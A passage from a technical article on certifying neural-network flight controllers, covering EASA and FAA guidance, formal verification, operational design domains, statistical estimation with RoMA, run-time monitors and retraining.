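where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If d is 5,000, a million examples give a gap of up to 17 percentage points with 95% confidence. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 620 million examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models. A proof avoids the problem for a property like the speed limit, because it already covers the states that training missed. But it gives no figure for average fuel use.

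A proof can't show that the requirement itself is right. One of the early ACAS Xu requirements was met even though the aircraft would nearly collide. EASA leaves it to people who know the system to judge whether a requirement is right. Data quality also remains a separate question. When training states come from a simulator, the engineer has to justify the equations and the choice of states instead of a set of recordings.

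The hardware must meet its own objectives. EASA says existing guidance doesn't account for some features of graphics processors, such as timing that can vary from run to run. Failure rates also depend on hardware. If a thruster valve sticks open once in a million hours, with catastrophic results, the function misses its target of 10⁻⁹ per hour by a factor of 1,000, regardless of what has been proved about the controller.

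Human factors also need separate evidence. At Level 2, the pilot has to understand what the system is doing and be able to take over. A closed-loop proof assumes that the network issues every command, so it stops applying when the pilot intervenes. If the pilot hands control back, someone has to check that the aircraft is in a state the proof covers.

The FAA and NASA are exploring a different approach, in which an applicant argues that a system has three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system not required for the specified behaviour does no unacceptable harm. A proof mainly supports correctness, but the FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

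Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this on a hypothetical level A system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Three cameras film the runway after touchdown, and networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading for the autopilot. An earlier version of the argument addressed only a level D system. Paul and colleagues found the approach promising but said it needs more work. The FAA sponsored the study, but it isn't FAA policy.

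### States that can't occur

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is approved to operate. It determines which inputs a verifier's proof has to cover. The simplest way to specify those inputs is a box that gives each one a range, often its range in the training data. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, objects that this treats the inputs as independent, although real measurements are often strongly correlated.

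Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 100 and never differ by more than 5 when both work. The box contains every pair of readings, but working sensors can produce only the pairs in about 10% of its area. If the verifier finds a counterexample with readings of 10 and 90, the controller may still be safe in normal operation.

The docking task has a similar problem. A box that allows up to 0.2 m/s on each axis also allows the deputy to move diagonally at 0.28 m/s. One metre from the chief, about a fifth of the velocities in the box break the speed limit. A controller that has obeyed the limit so far can't be in these states, so a failure there doesn't show whether it keeps to the limit.

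Impossible states also affect verification-in-the-loop training. Each counterexample that could never occur still becomes a training state, so a small network may lose useful behaviour by learning to handle it. In certified training, impossible states can dominate the worst-case bound.

Liu proposes the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. Existing verifiers can handle it directly. In the sensor example, with enough data, the hull is close to the narrow band of possible readings. The hull works less well for curved relationships. For example, if deputies always wait on a ring 100 m from the chief, the hull of their positions is the full disc, including the chief's position.

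Making the region too small is more dangerous than making it too large, because it leaves out states that may occur in flight. For example, a hull drawn around recordings from healthy sensors leaves out readings of 10 and 90, which a broken sensor might produce. The applicant then needs a separate fault detector or a proof that includes the fault.

EASA asks applicants to define how the parameter ranges in the operational design domain (ODD) depend on each other, to have experts review them, and to set requirements for monitoring the ODD in operation. A certificate V could help describe the dependencies, because the region where V(s) ≤ β accounts for correlations between position and velocity. If the flight computer checks V before handover, that check also monitors part of the ODD.

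### Proofs, statistics and monitors

Liu regards formal verification as a promising means of compliance for aerospace networks. Levy and Perl (2026) disagree in *Bounding the Black Box*, arguing that proofs don't scale to the networks people want to use because exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. They add that it requires access to the weights, which a supplier may want to keep secret. The neuron limit is only a rough guide, because difficulty also depends on the property being proved. Verifiers have proved small local properties of an image network with about 100,000 neurons, while the competition's docking controller, with 512, remains unverified.

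Levy and Perl want an authority to set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a statistical tool to estimate whether the system meets that limit. For a network that classifies inputs, their tool, RoMA, works in four steps:

1. Generate random variations of an input, up to a fixed size.
2. Run the network on each one and record its highest confidence in a wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, try to transform them so that they do.
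4. Use the fitted distribution to estimate how often a score would cross the failure threshold.

On the ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. The method works on networks of any design, and regulators wouldn't need to see the weights.

For very rare failures, the fitted distribution is the least reliable part of the estimate. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about 6 standard deviations above the average, while the largest of 1,000 samples typically lies little more than 3 above it, so the tool has to extrapolate the rest. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution. When they extend the method to a whole category of inputs, they bound the sampling error in the average score without assuming normality. With 95% confidence, a margin of 0.01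 takes about 18,400 sampled inputs, but 10⁻⁹ would take about 2 × 10¹⁸.

An applicant could combine the two approaches. A proof might show that a controller stays safe as long as its camera network's distance estimate is off by less than 0.5 m, and tests could then estimate how often larger errors occur. The chance of a failure in an hour is at most the sum of the chances for each image in that hour, even if errors tend to come in runs. With one image per second, meeting a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour using this bound would require fewer than 3 large errors per billion images. That is still very demanding for a function whose worst effect is "major", so the proof would need to show that the controller stays safe even after a few large errors in a row.

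Others rely on run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this among other methods and recommends new standards specific to AI. The FAA's roadmap raises the question of why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time. For docking, the reason may be that a backup can keep the deputy safe without ever completing the mission. EASA also limits how much the surrounding design can help, because it doesn't currently let applicants lower the software level of items inside the machine learning component.

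A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof seems the natural starting point for a small controller with a precise requirement and a few measured inputs. The safety argument for a large network that processes camera images will probably have to rely more on statistics and monitors.

### What happens when a controller is retrained

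The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which changes as it operates. A manufacturer may use flight data to retrain a learned system, but each new version needs its own safety assurance before release. EASA does not currently accept systems that learn in service, so the Citation's adaptive controller would be ineligible.

If the team retrains the controller, the old proof doesn't apply to the new weights. The requirement, the equations of motion and the qualification of the verifier can often stay the same, so the team may only need to run the verifier again. This is an advantage over evidence that depends on manual review, but rerunning the verifier can take hours or days, and the new network may fail where the old one passed. Compressing the network or converting it for the flight computer also changes what the verifier has to check.

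EASA warns that if a team changes its training because of poor test results, it may need a new, independent test set. Otherwise the team could keep adjusting the network until it happens to pass those particular tests. A sound proof avoids this problem because it covers the whole region, no matter how many attempts the team has made. Any performance figures reported with the proof still need fresh tests.

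EASA expects applicants to keep the training, validation and test data under version control, along with the tools that transformed them. For verification-in-the-loop training, it would make sense to also store the counterexamples, the verifier's version and settings, and the exact weights it checked. The team could also keep the old certificate V and use the verifier to check whether the new controller satisfies its conditions. If it does, the flight computer's check on V can stay unchanged.
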